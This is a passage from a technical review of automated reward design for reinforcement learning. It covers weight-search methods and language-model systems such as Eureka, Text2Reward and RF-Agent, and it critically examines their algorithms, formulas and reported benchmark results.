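Gupta and colleagues address the short horizon by training the policy until it roughly stops changing, then calculating how a different reward would have changed the end point. Let θ* be the final policy parameters and Δ the average policy update, which is zero at θ*. If η changes a little, θ* must shift so that Δ stays at zero:

(∂Δ/∂θ*) (dθ*/dη) + ∂Δ/∂η = 0

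Solving for dθ*/dη and applying the chain rule gives

dJ/dη = −(∂J/∂θ*) (∂Δ/∂θ*)⁻¹ (∂Δ/∂η)

This formula depends only on the end point, so the algorithm doesn't have to store every update that led there. Inverting the matrix exactly would be impractical for a large network, so Gupta and colleagues approximate the result with a series of products that take less computation. They then update the reward and resume training from the previous policy instead of starting again.

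Here η sets the weights of the task's own reward and the designer's hint in each state, and it can add a third term of its own. The method also learns the discount factor, favouring low values. A policy can do well with a low discount factor only if the reward quickly shows whether an action was good, so this also favours informative rewards.

In one experiment, the hints rewarded the agent for copying either a good policy or a poor one. The tasks were CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The best possible score is 500 on CartPole and about 1 on MountainCar.

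| How the agent used the hint | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added it to the task's reward | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Converted it to a potential-based term | 9 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Learning the weights slightly reduced performance when the hint was good and prevented a collapse when it was bad. The last row is not a fair test of potential-based shaping, because these hints depend on the agent's action as well as the state. With a discount factor below 1, the converted term penalises an agent for following a good hint at every step.

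A small change in the reward often leaves the best policy unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. Gupta and colleagues reduce this problem by penalising large policy parameters, which makes the final policy change more smoothly with the reward. The inner loop also stops after a set number of updates, so the policy only approximately reaches the end point that the formula assumes.

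### Tuning reward weights at scale

A simpler approach is to tune the weights of a hand-written reward by training many agents with different weights and keeping the best. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) did this at Google for a wheeled robot that senses obstacles with a laser scanner. The robot had to either reach a nearby goal or follow a long path marked by waypoints. Their method, AutoRL, shares its name with the wider field of automated reinforcement learning.

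For reaching a goal, the researchers wrote six reward terms, covering elapsed time, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, clearance from obstacles and arrival. Searching for the weights and the shape of the neural networks together would have been too expensive, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. They therefore split the search into two phases:

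1. Keep the networks fixed and search for reward weights. The fitness score is how often the robot reaches its goal or, for path following, the share of waypoints it reaches.
2. Keep the best reward fixed and search for the number of units in each network layer. The score is now the total training reward.

In phase 2, candidates can be scored by their training reward because they all use the same reward function, although a network could still collect more reward without completing more tasks.

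The search ran 1,000 trials, 100 at a time. The first 100 used random weights. After that, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES proposed new weights based on the scores so far. Each agent trained for 5 million steps, which took about 12 hours. The whole search took 12 days, compared with the 500 days it would take to train the agents one after another.

The best weights would have been hard to guess. The best reward for reaching a goal gave 16.1 for arriving and deducted only 0.12 for a collision, while the best one for path following deducted 34.2 for a collision.

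Chiang and colleagues tested the policies in three simulated office buildings that the agents had not trained in. The policies followed paths successfully 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 88.3 percent for a hand-tuned agent, and reached goals 89 percent of the time, compared with 86.5 percent. The gains of 23 and 26 percent reported in the abstract are relative to conventional planners that don't learn. The hand-tuned agents also tended to twirl, alternating between forward and reverse, which lengthened their routes and was risky because the scanner could not detect obstacles behind the robot. The AutoRL policies drove forwards smoothly. On a real robot, they covered about 240 metres in three runs without a collision.

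Some of the gains attributed to the reward search in this comparison may have come from the second phase, when the search also chose the networks. After the first phase, the best path-following agent still tended to lose skills it had learned, but this stopped after the second.

### Reward weights against ordinary hyperparameters

In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) ran only the first phase, to isolate the effect of the reward. They compared reward search with hyperparameter tuning, which searches over settings of the learning algorithm such as the learning rate and discount factor. They used four standard simulated tasks: Ant, Walker, Humanoid, and Humanoid Standup, in which a figure lying on the ground has to get up. The standard rewards already contained terms for progress, effort and staying alive, and all but Walker's also penalised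 impacts. The reward search changed only the weights of these terms. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents with PPO or SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that reuses old experience.

The researchers used two kinds of fitness score. One was a simple measure of the task, either distance travelled or height reached, and the other was the benchmark's standard return, calculated with its original hand-chosen weights. They did not score Humanoid Standup by whether the figure stood up, because few agents reached the required 1.4 metres. Many got stuck at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably sitting or kneeling, and a yes-or-no score would have counted these as equal failures.

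Tuned rewards beat the hand-tuned defaults throughout. They also beat hyperparameter tuning on all four tasks with SAC, but only on Walker and Humanoid with PPO. This pattern held for both fitness scores. The largest gain was on Humanoid with SAC, where agents scored by distance did 489 percent better than with hyperparameter tuning. The gains were relatively small on the simpler tasks. Reward tuning also produced more high-scoring agents for the same training budget.

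The comparison with hyperparameter tuning is more informative than the comparison with a default configuration. A search that keeps the best of up to 1,000 agents favours lucky training runs, which can exaggerate its advantage over the default, but hyperparameter tuning benefits from the same kind of luck. Faust and colleagues did not combine the two searches, so their results don't show how much reward tuning would add to an agent whose other settings were already well chosen.

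The best weights differed between the two algorithms. When Humanoid was scored on distance, the weight on progress was 2.7 times the weight on impacts with SAC, but only 0.23 times with PPO. This fits the idea that a reward has to suit the agent that learns from it, but the evidence is weak because quite different weights might score almost equally well, and a single search would return only one set.

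Choosing weights by distance or height alone generally gave policies about as good as choosing them by the standard return, so a designer could often avoid balancing several aims in the score. But in Humanoid Standup, a higher score did not always mean the intended behaviour. With SAC, the search that used height produced a humanoid that rose steadily to a crouch. The search that used the standard return produced the only humanoid that fully stood up, but it then kept falling over and getting up again.

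### What people still had to supply

A search over weights can only rebalance terms that someone has written. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's penalty for scraping the robot's calves, for example, could not have come from reweighting their existing terms. Similarly, Chiang and colleagues' path-following agents learned to drive well only after the researchers let the search also adjust the spacing of the waypoints and how close the robot had to get to each one. The search found good values for both after a person noticed that they mattered.

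Gupta and colleagues' method also starts from a hint the designer wrote. Sorg and colleagues could avoid hand-chosen features only in worlds small enough to give every combination of observation and action its own reward. Genetic programming could build new terms, but only from the variables and instructions the researchers provided.

Zheng and colleagues came closest to removing the need for hand-written reward terms, since their Atari bonus was a neural network that took the game's images as input. But they still relied on a game score that someone had already designed and that gave the agent frequent feedback. For a new robot task with only a yes-or-no measure of success, a person would still have to write the intermediate rewards.

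## How does a language model search for a reward function?

In 2023, several research groups used large language models to write intermediate rewards. These models are trained on vast amounts of text and code, and can write software from a description in plain English. Given a task and the simulator's source code, such a model can propose a whole reward program, including terms that no person listed beforehand. Its proposals are more likely to be worth testing than the random changes made by genetic programming, because it can draw on what its training data contained about physics, robots and reward design.

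Some researchers had already used a language model to score an agent's behaviour directly. A review, *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that this can require frequent calls to the model during training, and that the behaviour must first be converted into text. Rudin and colleagues' walking robots took millions of steps a minute, far too many for a large model to judge one by one. The model can instead write a reward program once, which the simulator then runs with little compute for thousands of robots in parallel.

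### The steps of a search

The best-known system of this kind is Eureka. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to propose candidates in the outer loop. One search goes through these steps:

1. **Prompt.** GPT-4 receives a short task description, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's code that computes the observations. The prompt leaves out the reference reward. It asks for a Python function that returns the total reward and also the value of each component.
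2. **Candidates.** GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently from the same prompt.
3. **Code check.** Programs that crash drop out.
4. **Training.** PPO trains one policy with each remaining program.
5. **Selection.** Each policy gets a fitness score, and the program behind the best policy survives.
6. **Summary.** A script lists how the fitness score, the episode length and each reward component changed during training.
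7. **Revision.** GPT-4 receives the surviving program with its summary and writes 16 new versions, which go back to step 3.

After five rounds, or 80 candidates, the search returns the best program from any round. The prompt includes only the best program from the previous round, so each round builds on that program even if an earlier one scored higher. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, training up to 400 policies per task. A search took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

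Writing many candidates at once also makes it likely that at least one will run despite coding errors. If each program independently runs with probability p, the chance that all 16 fail is (1 − p)¹⁶, which is about 1 percent even when p is only a quarter. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

The prompt includes general rules for interpreting the summary, but no advice about particular tasks. GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if the policy almost never succeeds. It should rescale, rewrite or remove any component that hardly changes during training, and shrink any component that is much larger than the others. An experienced engineer might follow the same rules when tuning a reward by hand.

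### A reward program and its revision

Ma and colleagues print several of these revisions in full. In one, the task is to make a two-legged figure run, and the fitness score measures its forward speed. Simplified, the winning program from the second round was:

```
def reward(speed, height):
    speed_term   = exp(speed / 1.0)
    posture_term = exp(height / 1.0)
    return speed_term + posture_term
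```

Here "height" is the height of the torso, which should reward the figure for staying upright. The table shows four of the summary's ten values for each quantity.

| Quantity | 1st value | 4th value | 7th value | 10th value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Fitness score | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |

By the end of training, the posture term made up less than 2 percent of the total and had barely moved. GPT-4 commented on this and wrote a new version:

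```
def reward(speed, height, actions):
    speed_term   = exp(speed / 5.0)
    posture_term = exp(height / 10.0)
    energy_term  = -exp(size(actions) / 5.0)
    return speed_term + posture_term + energy_term
```

At the same speed and height, the speed term would now be about 2.9 and the posture term about 1.1. Dividing the height by 10 makes the posture term even less sensitive to height, but the speed term shrinks much more, so posture matters relatively more. In the old program, lowering the torso by 0.4 metres reduced the reward by less than 1 percent as much as slowing down by 1 metre per second did. In the new one, the figure is about 8 percent. The new program also penalises large actions.

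The best fitness score during training rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the rise may be luck.

GPT-4's explanations are not always right. In another example, a robot hand has to turn an object to one target orientation after another. GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast, which applies above a speed of 5 radians per second:

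penalty = exp(−10 × (speed − 5))

This penalty is close to 1 just above the limit but only 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so an object that spins much too fast receives almost no penalty. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The search keeps programs that score well, even if GPT-4's code doesn't work as intended.

### Eight rewards for pressing a button

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces one round from a run of Eureka, which shows how little a code check can establish. The task is to press a button, and it comes from Meta-World, a collection of simulated exercises for a robot arm. The language model wrote eight rewards, with components for actions such as reaching the button and pressing it.

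In this benchmark, a program passes the check if it has the right form, uses no forbidden commands, runs for one simulated step within 60 seconds, and returns finite numbers. All eight reward programs passed. Each was then used to train one policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 percent of attempts, and the worst never pressed it. Eureka kept the reward that produced the best policy, and the model revised it using a summary of its components.

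Each reward was used to train only one policy, so some of the failures could be due to unlucky training runs. But the spread is wide enough to show why Eureka trains a policy for every program that runs. Stronger models have not removed this need, since the benchmark's searches use Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than GPT-4. Some later methods try to screen out bad rewards before training.

*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes the difficulty as a gap between understanding a task in words and computing it from the simulator's variables. "Keep the object stable" is a clear instruction, but a program could measure stability by changes in orientation, contact force, or both. Each version may seem sensible to a person reading the code, but the agent may learn from only one.

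### Eureka's results in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks, including the ANYmal and Humanoid tasks described earlier, came with Isaac Gym. The other 20 used a pair of robot hands for jobs such as throwing and catching an object, opening a bottle or pouring from a kettle. They compared Eureka's rewards with reference rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

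According to its abstract, Eureka outperformed the human-written rewards on 83 percent of the tasks, but this figure seems to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29, or 83 percent.

The abstract also gives an average improvement of 52 percent, which is not a rise in the success rate. For each task, Ma and colleagues calculated

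(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

where each name stands for the fitness score of policies trained on that reward, and "Sparse" means training directly on the fitness score. The human-written reward gets 1 on this scale if it beats the sparse one. Suppose the sparse reward leads to success in 10 percent of attempts and the human-written one in 40 percent. An improvement of 52 percent would then mean success in about 56 percent of attempts.

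Ma and colleagues limited each task's result to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few results were extreme. One reward function for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. It gave a reward of exp(20 × opening), which grows from about 7 when the drawer is 0.1 metres open to more than 2,400 at 0.39 metres, where the task counts as complete.

The PPO settings favored the human-written rewards, because they had been tuned for those rewards and Eureka used them unchanged. But Ma and colleagues reported the best of Eureka's five searches, which favored Eureka by comparing a reward chosen from up to 400 candidates with a single human design. They did train five new policies with each final reward, so they weren't simply reporting the luckiest run from the search.

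The results are unlikely to come from GPT-4 reproducing reference rewards from its training data. Both sets of tasks came out around or after the cutoff for that data. On the Isaac Gym tasks, Eureka's rewards mostly correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few that correlated negatively still produced much better policies.

### Which parts of the loop helped

To test the component summary, Ma and colleagues ran Eureka with feedback that contained only the fitness score. The average result on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 percent, with larger losses on the more complicated robots. Two rounds of 16 candidates also did better than one round of 32 on both sets of tasks. This benefit may depend on the task, since *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later found that splitting 16 candidates over several rounds clearly helped on only three of ten tasks. Eureka produced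 worse rewards with GPT-3.5 than with the stronger GPT-4, but they still matched or beat the human-written ones on most Isaac Gym tasks.

The summary is especially useful when every attempt fails, because the fitness score then doesn't show how to improve the reward. In one experiment, Eureka started from the human-written reward for the kettle task, which led to success in 11 percent of attempts. In the training run that GPT-4 received as feedback, the success rate never rose above 1 percent. The reward components still showed how close each hand was to its handle and whether the spout was approaching the bucket. After one round of revision, the best new reward led to success in 91 percent of attempts.

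When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from a human-written reward, the resulting reward outperformed both the human-written one and ordinary Eureka's in every task where they tried this. They suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at combining them into a reward. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, and they selected the tasks.

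Ma and colleagues used Eureka to train a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen through a repeating series of orientations. They first had Eureka find a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy with it. They then continued training with the same reward, but with the orientations of the spinning pattern as targets. The hand learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row, which they describe as the first demonstration of this skill on a simulated hand of this type.

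Eureka supplied the reward, but success also depended on a two-stage curriculum that people had designed. A policy trained on the spinning pattern from the start could not complete a single cycle, and neither could the first-stage policy without further training.

### Filling in a template

Language to Rewards, which Google DeepMind released a few months before Eureka, gives the language model much less freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wrote the reward terms themselves and had GPT-4 choose their weights and targets. The reward has the form

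R = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target ψᵢ, nᵢ turns that gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and wᵢ is the penalty's weight. For example, if the robot's body should be 0.6 metres above the ground, rᵢ is the body's current height minus 0.6.

GPT-4 first expands an instruction such as "sit down" into a description of the motion by filling in a template, then translates that description into code that sets the weights and targets. Without the template, GPT-4 often left out necessary steps. When asked to open a drawer, for instance, it wrote a reward for the drawer being open but not for moving the hand to the handle.

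A planner uses the simulator to find a short sequence of actions that should earn a high reward, carries out the first one, and plans again from the new state, all without training a policy. This happens in real time, so a person can watch the robot and type a correction straight away. Yu and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk with four typed instructions.

They tested the system on nine tasks for this robot and eight for an arm with a five-fingered hand, using ten responses from GPT-4 for each task and running each response 50 times. The system could solve 90 percent of the tasks, compared with 50 percent for a system in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills such as walking or closing the hand. The reward approach did best on movements that the ready-made skills did not cover.

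To get this reliability, people must write a template for each type of robot, and GPT-4 cannot add a term that the template leaves out. The rewards also cannot change over time, for example by rewarding a grasp first and a lift afterwards.

### Revising a reward from a person's comments

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the whole program, as Eureka does, but gets its feedback from people. GPT-4 starts from a compact description of the environment, which an expert writes in the style of Python code. The description lists the objects, their properties and useful functions, such as one that checks whether the gripper is holding something. If the program crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again, which reduced the share of faulty programs from 10 percent to nearly zero.

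On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards roughly matched or beat expert-written ones in success rate and speed of learning, without any revision after training. Xie and colleagues also trained two simpler robots to perform six movements, including flips and waving a leg. They judged the videos themselves and reported success rates between 94 and 100 percent.

Some of this performance came from human reward design. The prompt for one set of tasks lists the usual parts of a reward for handling objects, such as the distance from the gripper to the object, and recommends rewarding the task in stages. In one version of the method, GPT-4 also receives an expert-written reward for a similar task. Its reward for lifting a cube then has the same structure and constants as the expert's reward for picking up and moving a cube, so GPT-4 was probably adapting that example.

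To help the model revise its reward function, a person watches videos of the trained policy and comments in plain English. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 percent when GPT-4 had started with an expert example. The improvement was smaller without one. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, but they looked only at the videos and learning curves, not the code. Comments can also clarify what an instruction means. When a four-legged robot told to lie down ended up on its back, a comment about which way up its torso should be corrected it.

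| | Language to Rewards | Text2Reward | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the robot | Hand-written motion template and reward terms | Hand-written summary of the environment | The simulator's own code |
| What the model writes | Weights and targets | A reward program | A reward program |
| What produces the behaviour | A planner | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Basis for revision | A person's instructions | A person's comments on videos | Fitness score and component summary |

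Ma et al. and Xie et al. both compared their systems with versions of Language to Rewards and got better results on the harder tasks. However, both replaced its planner with reinforcement learning, which Yu et al. had not designed the system to use. These comparisons are good evidence that free-form programs are more flexible than templates for training policies, but they provide little evidence of how the original system would have performed.

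### What the search still needs from people

Eureka removes the need to write reward terms for each task, but it depends on a simulator that can train 80 policies in less than a day. It also needs variables that a program can read. For instance, the reward for turning an object uses its exact orientation, which the simulator provides but a real robot could only estimate from camera images. GPT-4 must also be able to interpret the variables. In one test, the simulator supplied 376 numbers in a single list, and comments in the code explained them. Eureka's reward made the simulated figure run at 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the human-written reward.

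Someone must also write the fitness score. For Eureka, this was often a single line of code, such as a test of whether an object was within 0.03 of its target. Writing the score is much easier than writing a full reward, but it has to match the task description. In the two-handed task DoorOpenInward, the benchmark's task description is to close an open door, but the score appears to count an open door as success. If so, GPT-4 would write rewards for closing the door, and the search would select the ones that left it open.

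A score can also be correct but incomplete. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian et al., 2026) ran Eureka with the newer GPT-5 and found that its rewards beat human-written ones on a set of 12 tabletop tasks. But when a humanoid robot had to push a package gently to a target, Eureka's reward led it to throw or kick the package there, which still scored as a success.

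People still choose the rest of the formulation, too. In Eureka's experiments, the observations, actions, episode endings and starting states came from the benchmarks, where engineers had already made them suitable for learning. Jaswal and colleagues later had a language model write the observations as well as the reward.

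## How have later methods changed the search?

Eureka passes only one reward program from each round to the next and discards the other 15. It also relies on the language model to set every number in the code and trains every policy from scratch. Methods published between 2024 and 2026 address these weaknesses, though several save training time in ways that can mislead the search.

### Searching a tree of past rewards

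A low-scoring reward may need only one more revision to work well. REvolve, published in 2025, therefore keeps a population of rewards instead of a single winner. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward in a tree, where each reward branches off from the one it revises. The tree also stores each reward's fitness score, a summary of its training and the model's explanation of the design. Each round of the search has four steps:

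1. Start at the root and keep moving to the branch with the highest branch score (defined below), until reaching a reward that has no revisions yet.
2. Ask the language model to revise that reward in one of five ways: change its components, change its weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards, reason from the revisions that led to it, or write something structurally different from rewards elsewhere in the tree.
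3. Train a policy with the new reward. If the code crashes, the model repairs it and updates the explanation to match.
4. Move the value of each earlier reward on the path part of the way towards the value of its best revision.

The branch score balances rewards that have done well against rewards the search has neglected:

score = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ [√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N) + v]

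Q is the branch's value, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and N_parent is the same count for the reward it branches from. The term v is the language model's rescaled estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. This estimate helps early on, when almost every policy scores zero and Q cannot distinguish the branches. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

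Suppose one branch has a rescaled value of 0.9 after eight visits and another has 0.5 after two, and the model rates them equally, so v can be left out. At λ = 0.6, the branches score 1.36 and 1.43, so the search explores the less-visited one. Once λ has fallen to 0.2, they score 1.05 and 0.81, so the search returns to the one with the higher value.

Gao and colleagues allowed each method 80 reward functions per search on seven Isaac Gym tasks. The scores below are averages on the scale that Ma and colleagues used for Eureka, where the human-written reward scores 1.

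| Model and tasks | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all seven tasks | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, without the cabinet task | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o, all seven tasks | 2.00 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4o, without the cabinet task | 1.19 | 1.34 |

An automated version of REvolve scored about the same as Eureka over all seven tasks. The cabinet task, in which a robot arm opens a drawer, distorts the averages because the human-written reward barely beat the sparse one there (0.11 against 0.04). Scores are divided by that gap, so RF-Agent's result of 0.79 with GPT-4o becomes a score of almost 11. Ma and colleagues had capped such scores, but Gao and colleagues did not. Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent still leads, but by much less, and the tree search helps the weaker model more than the stronger one.

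Gao and colleagues also compared methods on ten two-handed tasks, using GPT-4o-mini and 512 rewards per search. On tasks such as stacking blocks, RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the human-written rewards, while Eureka and REvolve did less than half as well. RF-Agent makes better use of each training run, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reduce the number of runs.

### Reusing components that worked

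When a language model rewrites a whole reward program, it can lose a component that was working. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, published in August, instead keep a pool of named components, each with a description of its purpose. The search repeats these steps:

1. The language model studies the latest training results and writes three new versions of the pool, adding, deleting or changing components in each.
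2. From each version, the search picks up to five components and adds them together with weights to form a reward.
3. PPO trains a policy with each reward.
4. The search discards versions that score well below the best so far and merges the rest. If two versions contain a component with the same name, it keeps the one from the better-scoring version. If no version is good enough, it goes back to the previous pool.

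Half of each component's weight comes from the language model's judgement and half from the correlation ρ between the component's value and the fitness score during training. For the second half, the search gives each component a share proportional to e^(ρ/0.25), so a component with a correlation of 0.8 gets about seven times the share of one with 0.3.

Correlation is weak evidence that a component helped. A posture term may rise during training because robots that run well also stay upright. Correlation also doesn't account for scale, so a component whose values are ten times too large keeps the same weight unless the model rescales it. Going back to the previous pool can also block a design that needs two changes, because if the first is harmful on its own, the search may discard it before making the second.

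Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 17 tasks. They ran three searches per task and kept the best, training 81 policies in total, about as many as they allowed Eureka and RF-Agent. On the seven Isaac Gym tasks, they report a 25.2 percent improvement over the better of those two methods. They use the same scale as Gao and colleagues, and the result again depends on the cabinet task.

| Average over Isaac Gym tasks | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
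|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2.13 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Without the cabinet task | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |

MLREF opened the drawer almost every time, while Eureka and RF-Agent did not, but Eureka had the highest average on the other six tasks. On ten two-handed tasks, MLREF's average success rate was 71 percent, compared with 66 percent for Eureka and 65 percent for RF-Agent, although MLREF was the best method on only two of them.

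Removing the pool lowered the average on three test tasks to 73 percent of the full method's. Nearly all of that loss came from stacking blocks, where the full method's success rate was 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.24 across seeds, so the evidence for the pool comes mostly from one noisy task. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o lowered the average to 41 percent, a larger drop than removing any part of the method caused.

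*R²E* (October 2026) also keeps the best rewards from the whole search and gives the language model separate roles for broad exploration and cautious refinement. It lists two open problems: how to combine lessons from failed and successful rewards, and how to decide when to stop.

### Good components with poor numbers

Language models are better at choosing what to reward than at setting the numbers in the reward function. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Eureka ran with DeepSeek-V3, performance got worse during the search on 23 percent of Isaac Gym tasks. In three quarters of those cases, the model had changed only the weights. On Humanoid, it kept switching between the same few sets of numbers without making progress.

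Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R**, separate the two jobs. To find a good structure, they keep a population of rewards divided into components. The language model revises some of them, and other candidates come from copying a component out of one reward into another, which needs no call to the model. They then fit the numbers without training a policy for each setting:

1. The language model writes several critic programs, each of which compares two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one.
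2. The critics vote on many pairs of segments, and the search keeps the pairs on which enough of them agree.
3. An optimiser adjusts the reward's numbers until it gives higher totals to the segments the critics preferred.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in total reward into a probability. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for two segments, the probability that A is better is

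P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

and the loss for a pair in which the critics preferred A is −ln P. Suppose a reward adds a term for reaching towards a cube and a term for lifting it, both with weight 1. In segment A, the robot lifts the cube and the terms sum to 2 and 1. In segment B, it hovers beside the cube, and they sum to 4 and 0. The totals are 3 for A and 4 for B, so P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. One gradient step of size 0.5 reduces the reaching weight to 0.27 and raises the lifting weight to 1.37. The totals become 1.90 and 1.08, P rises to 0.70 and the loss falls to 0.36.

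This takes much less computation than training a policy for every set of weights, but the chosen weights can only be as good as the critics, which come from the same kind of model that wrote the reward. According to the lay summary of *R**, at least three of five critics must agree. If each critic has to choose one of the two segments, at least three will always agree, so the rule filters out doubtful pairs only if critics can also declare a tie. Ranking segments correctly also doesn't ensure that an agent can learn from the reward. For example, a constant bonus at every step cancels out when comparing two equally long segments, but it can teach an agent to avoid finishing. On eight robot-hand and arm tasks, Li and colleagues' rewards led to faster learning and higher final success than Eureka's.

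Yang and colleagues leave the numbers to Bayesian optimisation. This technique fits a statistical model to the scores so far, which predicts a score, with a margin of uncertainty, for each untried set of weights θ. It then tries the set with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, y*:

EI(θ) = E[max(0, F(θ) − y*)]

If the best score so far is 0.7, a set of weights with an even chance of scoring 0.5 or 0.9 has an expected improvement of 0.1. A set certain to score 0.72 has an expected improvement of only 0.02, so the search tries the riskier set first. Each trial requires training a policy, so Yang and colleagues also try to avoid tuning rewards that aren't worth tuning. They ask the language model for many rewards and count how often each component appears. They drop rewards that duplicate another's components and give more trials to rewards with unusual components, which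 sometimes turn out to be valuable.

On 35 tasks, Yang and colleagues' method reached its best result with 48 percent fewer training runs than Eureka, though only 28 percent fewer on the 20 two-handed tasks. With equal budgets, it scored 45 percent higher than Eureka on the two-handed tasks and 76 percent higher on ManiSkill2, a set of robot-arm tasks. They report a gain of 132 percent on Isaac Gym, but their printed average scores, 3.42 and 1.61, give a gain of about 112 percent. Letting the language model tune the weights instead gave worse results for the same number of training runs, which supports their diagnosis.

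The test for duplicates treats two components as the same if either their text or their meaning is at least 95 percent similar. It could therefore wrongly match a term with a near-copy whose sign is reversed, even though one rewards what the other penalises.

### Rejecting rewards before training

CARD, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, writes one reward function per round and tests it on recorded behaviour before using it for training. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* explains, CARD stores successful and failed attempts from earlier rounds and calculates the reward each would have earned under the new function. If the function doesn't rank the successes above the failures, CARD revises it.

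This check would catch the simple bonus described earlier, which rewarded an agent more for looping than for finishing, if the store contained an attempt that looped. It cannot catch a loophole that no earlier policy has found, and it does not help with a hard task until some policy has succeeded at least once. A reward can also pass the check but be too sparse to learn from, such as one given only for success.

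CARD trains one policy per round, while Eureka trains several. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, CARD used about a tenth as much training as the other methods and scored lower, though by less than would be expected from the difference in training.

### Starting from an earlier policy

A robot that learned to walk under one reward has to learn again from nothing when Eureka tests the next. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, avoid this by giving each new policy part of what the best earlier one learned. Simply copying the old policy can fail, because a network that has finished training may adapt slowly to a different reward, or not at all. They therefore mix its parameters with random ones:

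θ_start = α θ_best + (1 − α) θ_random

At α = 1 the new policy is an exact copy, and at α = 0 it starts from scratch. The best value depends on the reward, so for each reward the method, called ROSKA, does the following:

1. Try a few values of α, training each mixture only briefly.
2. Use Bayesian optimisation to choose further values from the results.
3. Train the most promising mixture in full.

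If no reward in the batch beats the previous best, the language model writes another batch. Huang and colleagues report an average normalised improvement of 95.3 percent on complex robot tasks, using 89 percent as much data. The method therefore improved scores more than it reduced training.

A warm start makes it hard to tell whether a high score comes from the reward or the inherited policy. Suppose the first reward teaches a robot to walk and the second only penalises jerky movements. The second may score higher because the robot still walks and now moves smoothly, but a new robot trained on it alone would probably stand still. This matters little if only the final policy is needed, but anyone who wants to reuse the reward should train new policies from scratch with it, using several seeds. The short trials add a second risk, since the mixture that gives the fastest early learning may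 not end up best. Asking for new rewards until one beats the best score so far also favours lucky training runs.

### Sharing experience between rewards

Changing the reward doesn't change the physics. If a gripper moves two centimetres towards a cup, the record of that movement stays valid under any reward, and only the number attached to it changes. *LaRes*, a 2025 method by Li, Tang and colleagues, uses this to train several policies from one shared store of experience:

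1. The language model writes several rewards, and each one trains its own policy.
2. The policies put their experience into the shared store, where each record carries a score from every reward.
3. When the language model improves a reward, the method recalculates that reward's scores for all the old records.
4. Policies with weaker rewards restart from the best policy and continue with revised rewards.

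*LaRes* uses Thompson sampling to decide which policy gathers the next experience. For each policy, it draws a random value from the range of performance that is plausible given the results so far, then picks the policy with the highest value. Policies with good or uncertain results are therefore chosen more often. Because a sudden change of reward can make a policy collapse, the method also rescales new rewards and limits how far a policy's parameters can move. *LaRes* reports better sample efficiency and final performance than strong competing methods.

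Sharing data works only with algorithms that can reuse old experience, such as SAC, and not with PPO in its standard form. The stored data may also contain little of the behaviour that a new reward encourages, so training has to rely on guesses about how much reward that behaviour would bring. Because the policies learn from one another's data, a reward's score depends partly on the other rewards in the search. As with a warm start, this makes it uncertain how well the winning reward would work on its own.

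### Giving promising rewards more training

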